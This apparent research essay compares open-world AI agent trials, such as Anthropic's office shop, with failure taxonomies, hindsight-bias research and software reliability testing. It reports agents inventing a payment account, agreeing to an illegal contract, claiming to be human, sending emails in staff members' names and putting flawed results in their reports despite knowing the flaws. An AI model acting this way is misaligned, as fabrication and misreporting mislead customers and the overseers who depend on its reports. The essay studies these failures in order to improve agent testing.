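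In December 2025, Anthropic reported the all-night conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash. One of Seymour's messages set a target for the third quarter, so Seymour was probably working as manager that summer, after the system card came out. As in the test, two agents running on the same Claude model wrote to each other for hours without a person involved. But their model was different from the one in the test, and they had tools, sales targets and a shop to run.

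The language also differed. In a transcript in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, the copies share a "perfect silence" and exchange namastes. In the shop, the agents' talk of transcendence included a revenue figure and a count of the 27 notes that recorded the journey. Someone who had read the system card could have predicted that two Claude agents with an open channel might start talking like this while no people were awake, but it would have been harder to predict that they would do so even when they had a job to do.

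Ko and Geiping tested whether such end states occur more generally. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and found that each model's replies settled into its own region, whatever the topic. The regions remained distinct when the copies had no side to defend. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku, for example, drew other models into commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A manager running on a different model might therefore have changed the nightly chats or just picked up Claudius's habits.

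The table sets the main episodes against earlier descriptions of the weakness involved.

| Episode | Known weakness and an earlier description | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius invented a payment account | Invented facts (Maynez and colleagues, 2020) | Consequence: a customer could lose money |
| Claudius dropped discount codes, then restored them | Fading constraints (Yan and colleagues, 2024) | Consequence: lost income |
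| Two agents agreed to an illegal onion contract | Sycophancy (research from 2024) | Combination: the agent meant to check the deal ran on the same model |
| Luna lost track of its staff handbook | Lost history (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) | Consequence: nobody enforced the rules on lateness |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash talked all night | "Spiritual bliss" between copies (Anthropic, May 2025) | Combination: spiritual language mixed with sales reports |
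| Claudius claimed to be human | Persona drift (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2024) | Unclear, because nobody has established the cause |

### Whether the taxonomies need another category

Several groups have tried to list the ways agents fail. If the shop episodes fit these lists, that is evidence that they show familiar weaknesses. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in records of agents working together on tasks such as coding and mathematics. These include repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, and disobeying an assigned role. The all-night chats fit the first two fairly well. Claudius's role was to be a digital shopkeeper, so its claim to be human loosely fits the third.

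Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in agentic systems separates novel failures, which appear only in such systems, from existing ones that may matter more once a system can act. It lists hallucination as an existing failure. Claudius hallucinating a payment account would therefore count as an existing failure, regardless of how much money customers might have lost through it.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) published a much longer list that August in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They gave 100 scientific research tasks to eight combinations of model and harness. Experts read complete records without a checklist, grouped the failures they saw, and continued until further reading turned up nothing new. They identified 45 patterns, including invented results and goal drift. None concerns an agent's identity, and none would naturally cover two agents talking all night, since each agent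 worked alone. Fei and colleagues do not claim their list is complete.

The research agents' most common pattern does have a parallel in the office machines. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion anyway. One agent wrote that its headline result was uninterpretable because the model it had beaten was almost certainly broken, but still put the result in its abstract. The gpt-oss-20b agent did something similar on a smaller scale when it reminded itself not to fabricate names and then invented four. Andon Labs reported that case a year earlier, but only the 800 sandboxed runs showed how common the pattern was among research agents.

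Whether an episode fits a taxonomy depends heavily on how broad the categories are. Fei and colleagues define goal drift as gradually straying from the user's original objective. That could cover the transcendence chats, the emails to Anthropic's security team and perhaps the blazer. A taxonomy with a category this broad will rarely need a new one, but the category gives testers little idea of what to try.

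Fei and colleagues attribute the failures to one limitation, that agents do not reliably check their work, revise it or question their approach. This explanation would be more useful if it predicted which agents fail and when. It does suggest a remedy for unsupported claims, which is to have the agent compare its report with its own files before submitting it, because the files often contain the contradicting evidence. Fei and colleagues did not test this remedy.

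### A label tested against a prediction

Almost any failure is easy to label in hindsight. An explanation should also predict when the failure will occur and what the agent will do next. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) tested an explanation of this kind on a real agent, and the explanation failed the test.

The agent, called Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenClaw. Between conversations, it received automatic "heartbeat" prompts to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, its user said hello. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and said it couldn't talk to the user on Discord, where they were already talking. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive exchanges had gradually displaced the persona. This was a reasonable guess given the research on drift, and it implied that more heartbeats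 should produce more failures.

Fraile Navarro rebuilt the situation with the same model and ran 46 trials, including an exact replay of the original conversation, and none failed. By the usual 95% standard, that rules out a failure rate above about 6% under those conditions. He then read the software and found that it sent the instructions describing Paul only when a session began. Whenever the session resumed, the model received the conversation history without them.

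Fraile Navarro recreated this fault and varied the number of heartbeats between one and 15. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions with the fault, and in none of 20 sessions where the software sent the instructions every time. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so the failure didn't require repeated heartbeats. Even without the instructions, the agent stayed in character in all 20 trials where it had just had a conversation with a person that contained many details about Paul. When he restored the instructions after a heartbeat, the agent answered as Paul in all ten trials.

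The failure was a new combination of fairly ordinary parts: a software fault, an uninformative automatic message and the model's tendency to return to its default identity. "Persona drift" would have been a fair description of what the user saw, but it suggested the wrong cause. Someone relying on it might have sent fewer heartbeats, which would not have helped. Developers have since reported the same software fault in other agent software. Fraile Navarro tested only one model and one main set-up, so the failure rates may not apply to other agents.

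The same mechanism probably doesn't explain Claudius's behavior. Agents that lost Paul's instructions went back to calling themselves Claude, an AI assistant, while Claudius moved away from that identity.

The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about Claudius's recovery. In the original incident, Paul seemed to return to normal once the user contradicted it. In the replications, the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 agents that appeared to have recovered who was speaking. By his final coding, only one still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. Anthropic reports that Claudius went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be a person, which is good evidence that its behaviour recovered but doesn't show how it would have answered if asked who it was.

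## How hindsight distorts claims that a test would have caught a failure

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of a subject that then had more than 800 papers, describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. Anyone who knows that Claudius and Seymour Cash agreed to an illegal onion contract can think of a test that would have caught it, but the bias makes it harder to judge whether anyone would have thought of that test beforehand.

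Hindsight bias can affect most arguments about the shops. Critics who say a good evaluation would have found a failure have already read about it. Vending-Bench came out weeks before Claudius claimed to be human, but people have searched its records for warnings already knowing what happened in the shop.

### The original experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) was the first direct test of the bias. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words, one of them about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability of each without learning how the war ended. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that gave each group a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups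 read a false ending.

Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Being told falsely that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across the passages and groups, participants rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In terms of odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a reason to expect more hindsight bias about strange failures than about ordinary ones.

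Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the outcome rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while students who thought the British had won rated it at 5.78. Someone who reads the Vending-Bench records after hearing about Claudius may similarly give too much weight to the time a model described itself as a character in a story.

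Trying to ignore the outcome helped very little. When Fischhoff asked new participants to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who had not been told it. When he asked a second group to guess the answers of students who did not know, the difference was 8.7 points. A critic who tries to imagine what a test designer would have listed in early 2025 has much the same task as the second group.

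Some of the change in people's estimates can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws give two red and two blue balls and the fifth is blue, blue should then seem more likely than 50%. Similarly, anyone who sees an agent invent a payment account should raise their estimate of how often similar agents will invent things. The mistake is to assume that people already had this higher estimate before the event.

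### Scientific results and later replications

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same bias in judgements of research, in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Participants read descriptions of experiments, and some learned the results while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Participants who also had to explain how the opposite result might have come about showed less bias, but still some. Slovic and Fischhoff worried that observers would call a result predictable and conclude that the study "need not have been conducted". That is very close to the argument against running a real shop.

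Later research suggests that the bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who knows the outcome will give it the higher rating about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an effect of similar size and estimated that at most 7–27% of people might make a different decision because of it.

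Replications have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) closely repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to ignore the outcome, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. It also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a difference of only 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failed replication in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, but the summary is so similar to Seda and colleagues' that both may describe the same sample.

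*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) also found little bias when online workers and psychology students judged the results of four studies. But all the participants had to explain an alternative result before giving a rating, which may have removed the bias.

An effect of this size does not justify dismissing every claim that a failure was predictable, because a shift of ten percentage points would not make an inconceivable failure look obvious. But Fischhoff's participants were given the four possible outcomes, whereas nobody gave Andon Labs a list that included an illegal onion contract. These experiments measured how likely a listed outcome seemed, so they provide little evidence about how badly people judge whether they would have thought of an outcome at all.

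### Three meanings of "would have found this"

The claim that a well-designed evaluation would have found a failure can mean any of these:

1. Someone could write a test for it now.
2. Someone would have written the test then, without having seen the failure.
3. Someone had already written it.

Once a failure is known, someone can almost always write a test for it. A tester who has heard of the Onion Futures Act could now offer a simulated shop the same contract. That would be a useful check on the next model, but it is no evidence that the real shop was unnecessary, because the idea for the test came from running the real shop. The value of exploration depends on what people had done, or would have done, without it.

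To show that someone had already written the test, a critic needs a test or test plan that dates from before the trial and covers a setting that could have produced the failure. An earlier description of the behaviour is weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic had already reported "spiritual bliss" between idle copies of Claude, but a test matching the trial would have left two agents alone overnight with a business to run.

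The claim that someone would have written the test is the hardest to check and the most prone to hindsight bias. To write the test, someone must think of the failure, consider it worth testing, and choose the right circumstances. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, but no launch evaluation tracked it. A test that used a single lie would probably have missed how easily Claudius could be deceived.

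A claim that a test would have caught a failure should also include a date for when that would have happened. If benchmark builders would have found the failure only two years later, businesses could have suffered from it in the meantime.

### When organisers overstate the surprise

People who run open-world experiments can make the opposite mistake and present a foreseeable failure as a discovery. Hindsight bias alone would tend to make them see a surprising failure as foreseeable. In a study Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Many events they had originally called very unlikely did occur, but they remembered almost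 no such surprises.

Organisers still have publicity and commercial reasons to exaggerate. Backlund's statement that his team did not anticipate customers' strange requests comes from an interview the following year. He may well be right, but a list of expected problems written before the shop opened would be much better evidence.

Munnich and Ranney (2019) treat hindsight bias as a case in which weak surprise is misleading. Strong surprise can mislead too, because an organiser may be sincerely surprised by something that other researchers have already described but the team has not read about. Luna's lost handbook, for example, was a known type of failure. It would be safer for someone outside the team to search for reports published before a cut-off date fixed at the start of the trial.

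The choice of which episodes to retell also distorts the comparison. If the dull failures are also the ones testers would have predicted, dropping them makes the agent's behaviour look less predictable than it was. A fair comparison therefore needs every incident above some threshold, including the dull ones.

### A test with sealed predictions

One way to find out what experts would have predicted is to ask them before the run. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole et al., 2018) recommends a similar practice for scientific studies in general, called preregistration, in which researchers fix their questions and analysis before seeing the results.

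Writing a plan down may not change how expected the results seem afterwards. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, preregistration had practically no correlation with how expected the results seemed (r = −0.01). In the dispute over agents, though, a written prediction is useful mainly because other people can check it.

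The following procedure is a proposal based on this research, not an established protocol.

1. **Brief the experts.** The organisers tell independent experts which model, tools and instructions the agent will have, how long it will run and who can contact it. The group includes people who build benchmarks and people who operate agents commercially.
2. **Collect the lists.** Each expert writes down the failures they expect, up to a fixed number. Every entry states the circumstances and what the agent will do. The expert also marks the entries they would actually spend money on testing.
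3. **Seal them.** A third party keeps the lists until the run is over. If the organisers read them, they might steer the agent towards or away from the predicted failures.
4. **Record the incidents.** Someone who has not seen the lists describes every incident above a threshold set beforehand. The descriptions cover what the agent saw, what it did and what happened next, without explaining it or calling it bizarre. This matters because, as the dissertation *I knew it all along* found, an article distorted by hindsight can increase the reader's own bias.
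5. **Add comparisons.** Another writer invents plausible incidents that never happened, to serve as decoys. A second group of experts reads about the real incidents and then lists what they think they would have predicted.
6. **Score the matches.** Judges compare the lists with the incidents by rules that the organisers fixed before the run. The judges do not know which lists came first or which incidents are real.

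If the experts who already know the incidents score much better than those who wrote sealed lists, the gap directly measures hindsight bias about agent failures. Fischhoff made much the same comparison with the war in Nepal. The blinding will be imperfect, because an entry with a detail as specific as a blue blazer probably came from an expert who already knew the incidents.

### How a vague prediction inflates the score

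Suppose an agent handles bookings and orders parts for a bicycle repair shop for six weeks. The organisers record 12 incidents and mix them with 12 decoys. One expert's list contains only specific entries, such as "when a customer claims a mechanic promised a free repair, the agent agrees without checking". The judges match these entries to three real incidents and one decoy.

Suppose the expert had also written "the agent will hallucinate". If the rules count this prediction, it covers five more of the real incidents and five more decoys. The five incidents are an invented part number, a mechanic who does not exist, a false delivery date, a made-up warranty and a meeting that never took place.

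| List | Real incidents matched | Decoys matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific entries only | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 2 |
| With "the agent will hallucinate" added | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 2 |

The expert now appears to have predicted two-thirds of what went wrong, but the extra entry did no better on real incidents than on imaginary ones.

The evidence is too weak to show that even the specific entries match real incidents more often than decoys. If they matched both equally often, a result at least as favourable as three against one would still occur about 30% of the time. A convincing answer would need many more incidents, probably from several trials.

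Requiring every entry to name the circumstances of the failure would exclude vague ones such as "the agent will hallucinate". But too strict a rule would be unfair to the expert. For instance, an expert who predicted that a customer would claim a free repair would get no credit if the customer claimed a free helmet instead. The judges could ask whether a test based on the entry would have exposed the incident, but they already know about the incident, so hindsight could affect their answer. Having a tester who has not seen the incidents write a test from the entry, and then running it on the same agent, would cost more but be more reliable.

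### Forecasts of research results

Social scientists have been collecting predictions of this kind for several years, though they predict numerical results rather than lists of failures. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposed gathering forecasts systematically before a study's results are known. In a passage quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, the paper points out that people usually judge how novel a result is after they know it, when hindsight bias has set in.

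*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study that shows the benefit of recording forecasts. Researchers gave strangers supposedly lost wallets to see how many they would return to the owners. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The recorded forecasts show that the economists did not expect people to make more effort to return a fuller wallet, though this might seem obvious to someone who reads only the results.

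The project that DellaVigna and colleagues proposed became the Social Science Prediction Platform. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 of the platform's projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not increase accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tested 15 ways to motivate people doing a simple task and found that the average of 208 experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones.

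Other forecasts have been less impressive. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, correctly predicted the results of 73% of 103 replication attempts. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* found that social scientists forecasting trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction did no better on average than simple statistical models. Experts in the relevant subject did better than other forecasters in that study, unlike in DellaVigna and Vivalt's.

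These results suggest that a sealed-prediction test should include many experts rather than rely on one confident authority. Their lists would be harder to combine than numerical estimates, whose errors can cancel out when averaged. Combining lists only adds entries, and a longer list will match more incidents by luck, which makes the decoys more important.

Forecasters in these studies also had an easier task than someone predicting an agent's failures. The economists only had to estimate how many lost wallets would be returned, not list everything that might happen when a stranger receives one.

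Researchers have recorded far fewer advance predictions for agents. Kapoor and colleagues chose their main measures before the App Store trial, but choosing to count interventions is different from predicting that the agent will invent a phone number. Williams and colleagues came closer with their forecasts for GPT-5.4, but they predicted how often a chatbot, rather than an agent running a business, would misbehave in ways they had already defined. It is unclear whether anyone has sealed a list of expected failures before an open-world agent experiment. Claims about what experts would have foreseen in the shops therefore depend heavily on memory and argument.

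## What software engineering learned from long runs and live trials

Software engineers were debating planned tests and live use long before open-world agent experiments began. Planned tests can cover a long list of cases, but some faults appear only after a program has run for days, and others only when real users try it. Engineers look for these faults by running systems for long periods (soak testing), deliberately breaking parts of live services (chaos engineering) and giving early versions to volunteers (beta programs).

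### A clock that drifted

In a soak test, engineers run a system under load for hours or days and watch for damage that builds up, such as a disk filling with logs. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure of this kind at the streaming company Netflix. A program kept its requests to an overloaded server in a queue with no size limit, and over time the queue used up the program's memory, a problem that a short test might well have missed.

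In a much more serious case, a Patriot missile defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where the radar should next look for a missile, the computer converted this count into a form that allowed fractions, but it had only 24 bits for the result. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, recounts that the conversion cut the clock values slightly short. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth counted. After 100 hours,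 the total was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s.

A Patriot would lose track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running. This battery had been on for more than 100 hours, and by then the area its radar searched had shifted by about 687 metres.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, moving every few hours. In the Gulf, units stayed in place to guard airfields and cities. A tester who followed the original plan would have seen errors of hundredths of a second at most. GAO mentions an endurance test after the disaster and none before it. Once someone knew about the fault, testing for it would have been easy. Because the error depended on the clock's reading, a tester could in principle have started the clock at 100 hours instead of running the system that long.

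Live use did reveal the fault, two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so after 20 hours it would reach 50% and the system would lose its target. Army officials did not calculate this. They thought the Israelis were unusual in running the system for so long, and they warned other users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

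The Israelis had measurements because they had attached data recorders. American commanders had decided against this because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. So the difficulty was partly in noticing the fault and partly in acting on it.

The case is good evidence that long runs expose faults that shorter tests miss. It is weaker evidence for live trials, since a laboratory could have found the error by leaving a Patriot switched on. But testers learned only from the field that crews would leave it on, much as Andon Labs learned from customers that they would place orders with its shop.

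Agent failures can't be extrapolated from early data the way the Patriot's clock error could. That error grew at a constant rate, so eight hours of data were enough to predict its size at the twentieth hour. Ding and colleagues found that persona drift in agents appeared by the first tenth of a work session and then stopped growing. A restart also may not fix an agent, because it clears the context window but not the agent's notes, where a false belief can survive. And a Patriot tester could have set the clock forward, but nobody knows exactly what to change in an agent to simulate a long run. The closest method is to give the agent a history that another model has already spoiled, as Menon and colleagues did.

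### Breaking live systems on purpose

Netflix engineers test their service while customers are using it. Their best-known tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The company has also run a monthly exercise, Chaos Kong, in which engineers simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres and redirect its traffic.

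Basiri and colleagues set out four principles behind such tests. Engineers should state a hypothesis in terms of the system's normal behaviour, introduce real-world events, run the experiments in production (on the live service), and automate them so that they keep running as the system changes. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method last updated in March 2019, adds a fifth, which is to minimise the "blast radius", or the harm an experiment does to customers.

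Chaos engineers assume that complex systems behave regularly enough to be predicted, and they need a way to measure normal behaviour. Netflix, for example, counts how many videos customers start each second, a figure that rises and falls predictably over the day.

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, give a worked example. Netflix has a service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. The hypothesis is that if this service fails, people will lose their place but can still watch videos. The experiment then goes as follows:

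1. The software picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% as a control group.
2. It makes two small copies of the system that normally asks for viewers' places. The original has 180 servers and each copy has two. One group's traffic goes to each copy.
3. For the experimental group, every request for a viewer's place returns an error.
4. The software counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and stops early if customers are suffering too much.
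5. A slower statistical analysis compares the groups at the end.

These experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. Even with precautions, live tests can go wrong. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on chaos engineering, describes experiments in which cascading failures reached more users than intended and engineers had to make an emergency stop.

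The engineers accept this risk because they cannot reproduce all of Netflix in a laboratory. The 2017 paper recommends live experiments even for a system that engineers could copy in full, since artificial clients never behave quite like real ones. Other practitioners may be less committed to live experiments. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the method, found surprisingly few sources that discussed running experiments in production. The 2017 paper also cites a study that found 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling nonfatal errors. That study is called *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a title that fits the case for benchmarks better than the case for live experiments.

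Chaos engineering is better evidence for testing in live settings than for free exploration. It is confirmatory research in an open setting, because engineers choose a fault and test whether the service copes with it. Chaos Monkey randomly chooses which machine to shut down, but the engineers have already decided that one will be shut down. The effects can still surprise them, since the service sometimes fails when they expected it to cope, but somebody had to think of injecting the fault. An engineer at the office shop could have tested how Claudius responded when a supplier failed to deliver, but that test would not have revealed anything about tungsten cubes.

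The method also requires many users. Netflix can compare 1% of its users with another 1%, but a shop with one agent has no control group. The Stockholm café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days by November, and a figure that small would vary by about three from day to day by chance alone. A count of sales also would not have revealed the emails Mona sent in the name of Andon Labs employees. Netflix can end an experiment by withdrawing the fault, but that would not undo emails an agent had already sent. Engineers can more safely inject faults into an agent's tools inside a sandbox, as Ye and colleagues did.

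### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

How much live use it takes to find a fault depends on how often the fault causes trouble. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published figures on this, based on failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his data and give these averages:

| Average time before the fault causes a failure for one user | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
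|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. The top row has about 80 times as many faults as the bottom row, but each fault in the bottom row causes failures about 3,000 times as often. Together, the few faults in the bottom row therefore cause nearly 40 times as many failures as all those in the top row. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products.

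A soak test would need luck to catch a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use. IBM could see such faults because it had many customers. Among 5,000 customers, each fault would cause a failure about once a year. This is the best quantitative support for the view that ordinary commercial use finds faults that tests miss.

A test designer can also read the same table as a reason not to look for rare faults. The two rarest classes accounted for 61.6% of IBM's fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would meet. Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should draw their cases at random from the way people are expected to use a program. They calculate that this is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as trying to cover every path through the code. They were promoting their own development method, and their calculation treats every failure as equally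 bad. A fault that wiped a customer's database once in 5,000 years on average would wipe 20 databases a year if the product had 100,000 customers.

The café's unusable eggs and Luna's failure to act on lateness don't look like rare faults in this sense, because Mona's bad orders recurred from the first week and Luna's inaction lasted for months. Nobody has a table like Adams's for agents, so it is unclear whether most of their failures recur often or are many different failures that each occur rarely.

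### What volunteers find

A beta program gives a developer some of those years of use before the general release. Volunteers install a nearly finished version, use it for their own purposes and report what breaks. They bring old files, unusual hardware and combinations of programs that testers in a laboratory would not think to try. Because they know the software less well than its developers do, they also misread instructions in ways the developers would not.

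Adams's figures allow a rough estimate of what a live trial would find. If 10,000 volunteers use a program for a month, as heavily as a typical IBM customer did, they supply about 833 years of use. In that time, a fault that causes a failure once every 50 years on average would cause about 17 failures, and one that causes a failure once every 5,000 years would have about a 15% chance of causing any. If only one failure in ten is reported, the chance of at least one report is about 81% for the more common fault and under 2% for the rarer one.

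Volunteer reports have well-known weaknesses. People who sign up for unfinished software tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than later customers. They may avoid using it for important work, so faults that appear only in that work stay hidden. They usually notice a crash but can easily overlook a wrong total that looks plausible. Many reports repeat one another or leave out the steps that led to the problem.

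A short beta test may also reveal only the kinds of faults that appear early. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied faults in a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of circumstances that triggered them changed over that time.

The Anthropic employees who used the office shop were much like beta volunteers, although unusually keen to break it, and they lost interest as volunteers often do. Volunteers can also like behavior that they should report as a problem, as users in OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update seemed to. A good bug report for ordinary software lets the developer repeat the steps and watch the program fail, but a report that an agent claimed to be human gives the developer nothing so definite to repeat.

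### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system has run without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence this should give someone who had no earlier evidence about its reliability. If the clean run has lasted for a time t₀, the chance that the system will run for a further time t without failing is

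t₀ / (t₀ + t).

One way to reach this result is to begin by treating every constant failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ has a chance e^(−λt₀) of surviving the first run, so the clean record makes high rates less plausible in that proportion. Averaging the chance of further survival, e^(−λt), over the rates as they now stand gives the formula. (The rule of three answers a related question, how high the rate could still be.)

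After a month without a failure, an agent running a shop would have an even chance of another clean month and about an 8% chance of a clean year. It would need 19 clean months to have a 95% chance of one more. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with aircraft, which were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

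Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one set of test data, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so those that remain tend to be rarer, like the ones at the top of Adams's table.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method of judging results. Cheap simulations of agents have the same problem because they rely on automatic judges that miss many failures.

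The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

### Code that stays the same and models that change

A fault in ordinary software usually remains until someone changes the code. Some faults depend on exact timing and are hard to reproduce, but an engineer with a log of the inputs can often make the program fail again, fix the fault, and add a test that runs on every later version. A rare fault that one customer encounters can therefore lead to a fix for everyone.

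A model can respond differently to the same history because the software that runs it usually picks each token partly at random. When Andon Labs replayed the radio request, Gemini 3.5 Flash complied only about half the time. Researchers may therefore be able to estimate how often a failure recurs by replaying its log many times, but a single replay without the failure is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

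Replacing the model can change the rate completely. Opus 4.8, for example, always refused the same request. A list of agent failures or a clean record therefore goes out of date in a way that IBM's list did not. The office shop ran on three successive models in 2025, so none ran long enough to build a 19-month record.

Even a small change to ordinary software weakens the evidence from earlier runs, and a new model is a far larger change than a bug fix. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced came from attempts to fix earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only apparent way to rule out a new fault was a long run after each fix.

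A developer might point to a good record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last five models had each run a shop safely, the sixth would have about an 86% chance of doing so. This assumes that each new model is an independent trial with the same chance of success, which they thought was probably optimistic even for conventional software.

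The older methods apply better to an agent's scaffold, which is mostly conventional code. Andon Labs' software identified Slack users to its agents only by name, a weakness that changing the model would not have fixed. The missing instructions that Fraile Navarro traced also came from a fault in the code. Even so, replaying the original conversation did not reproduce the failure, and he found the cause only by reading the software.

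## How to design an open-world experiment that can surprise its designers

An open-world experiment reveals an unanticipated failure only if the setting can produce the failure, the failure occurs during the run, and someone notices it. Designers can make each of these more likely, but most improvements cost money, and some make a failure harder to explain afterwards.

### Widening what the setting can produce

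Giving agents an aim and letting them choose the method is the simplest way to get behaviour nobody planned for. AI Village once asked its agents to design an experiment and run it on human participants. The agents recruited 39 people but forgot a control condition, and the organisers had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. In a chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used a chess program, Stockfish, instead of choosing their own moves. The designers would not have seen these failures if they had written the experimental protocol themselves and blocked outside chess programs.

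Real customers widen the range of requests because they want things for their own reasons. Besides asking for tungsten cubes, Anthropic's staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price and persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Most of this would not have happened if the shop had taken orders only from a menu.

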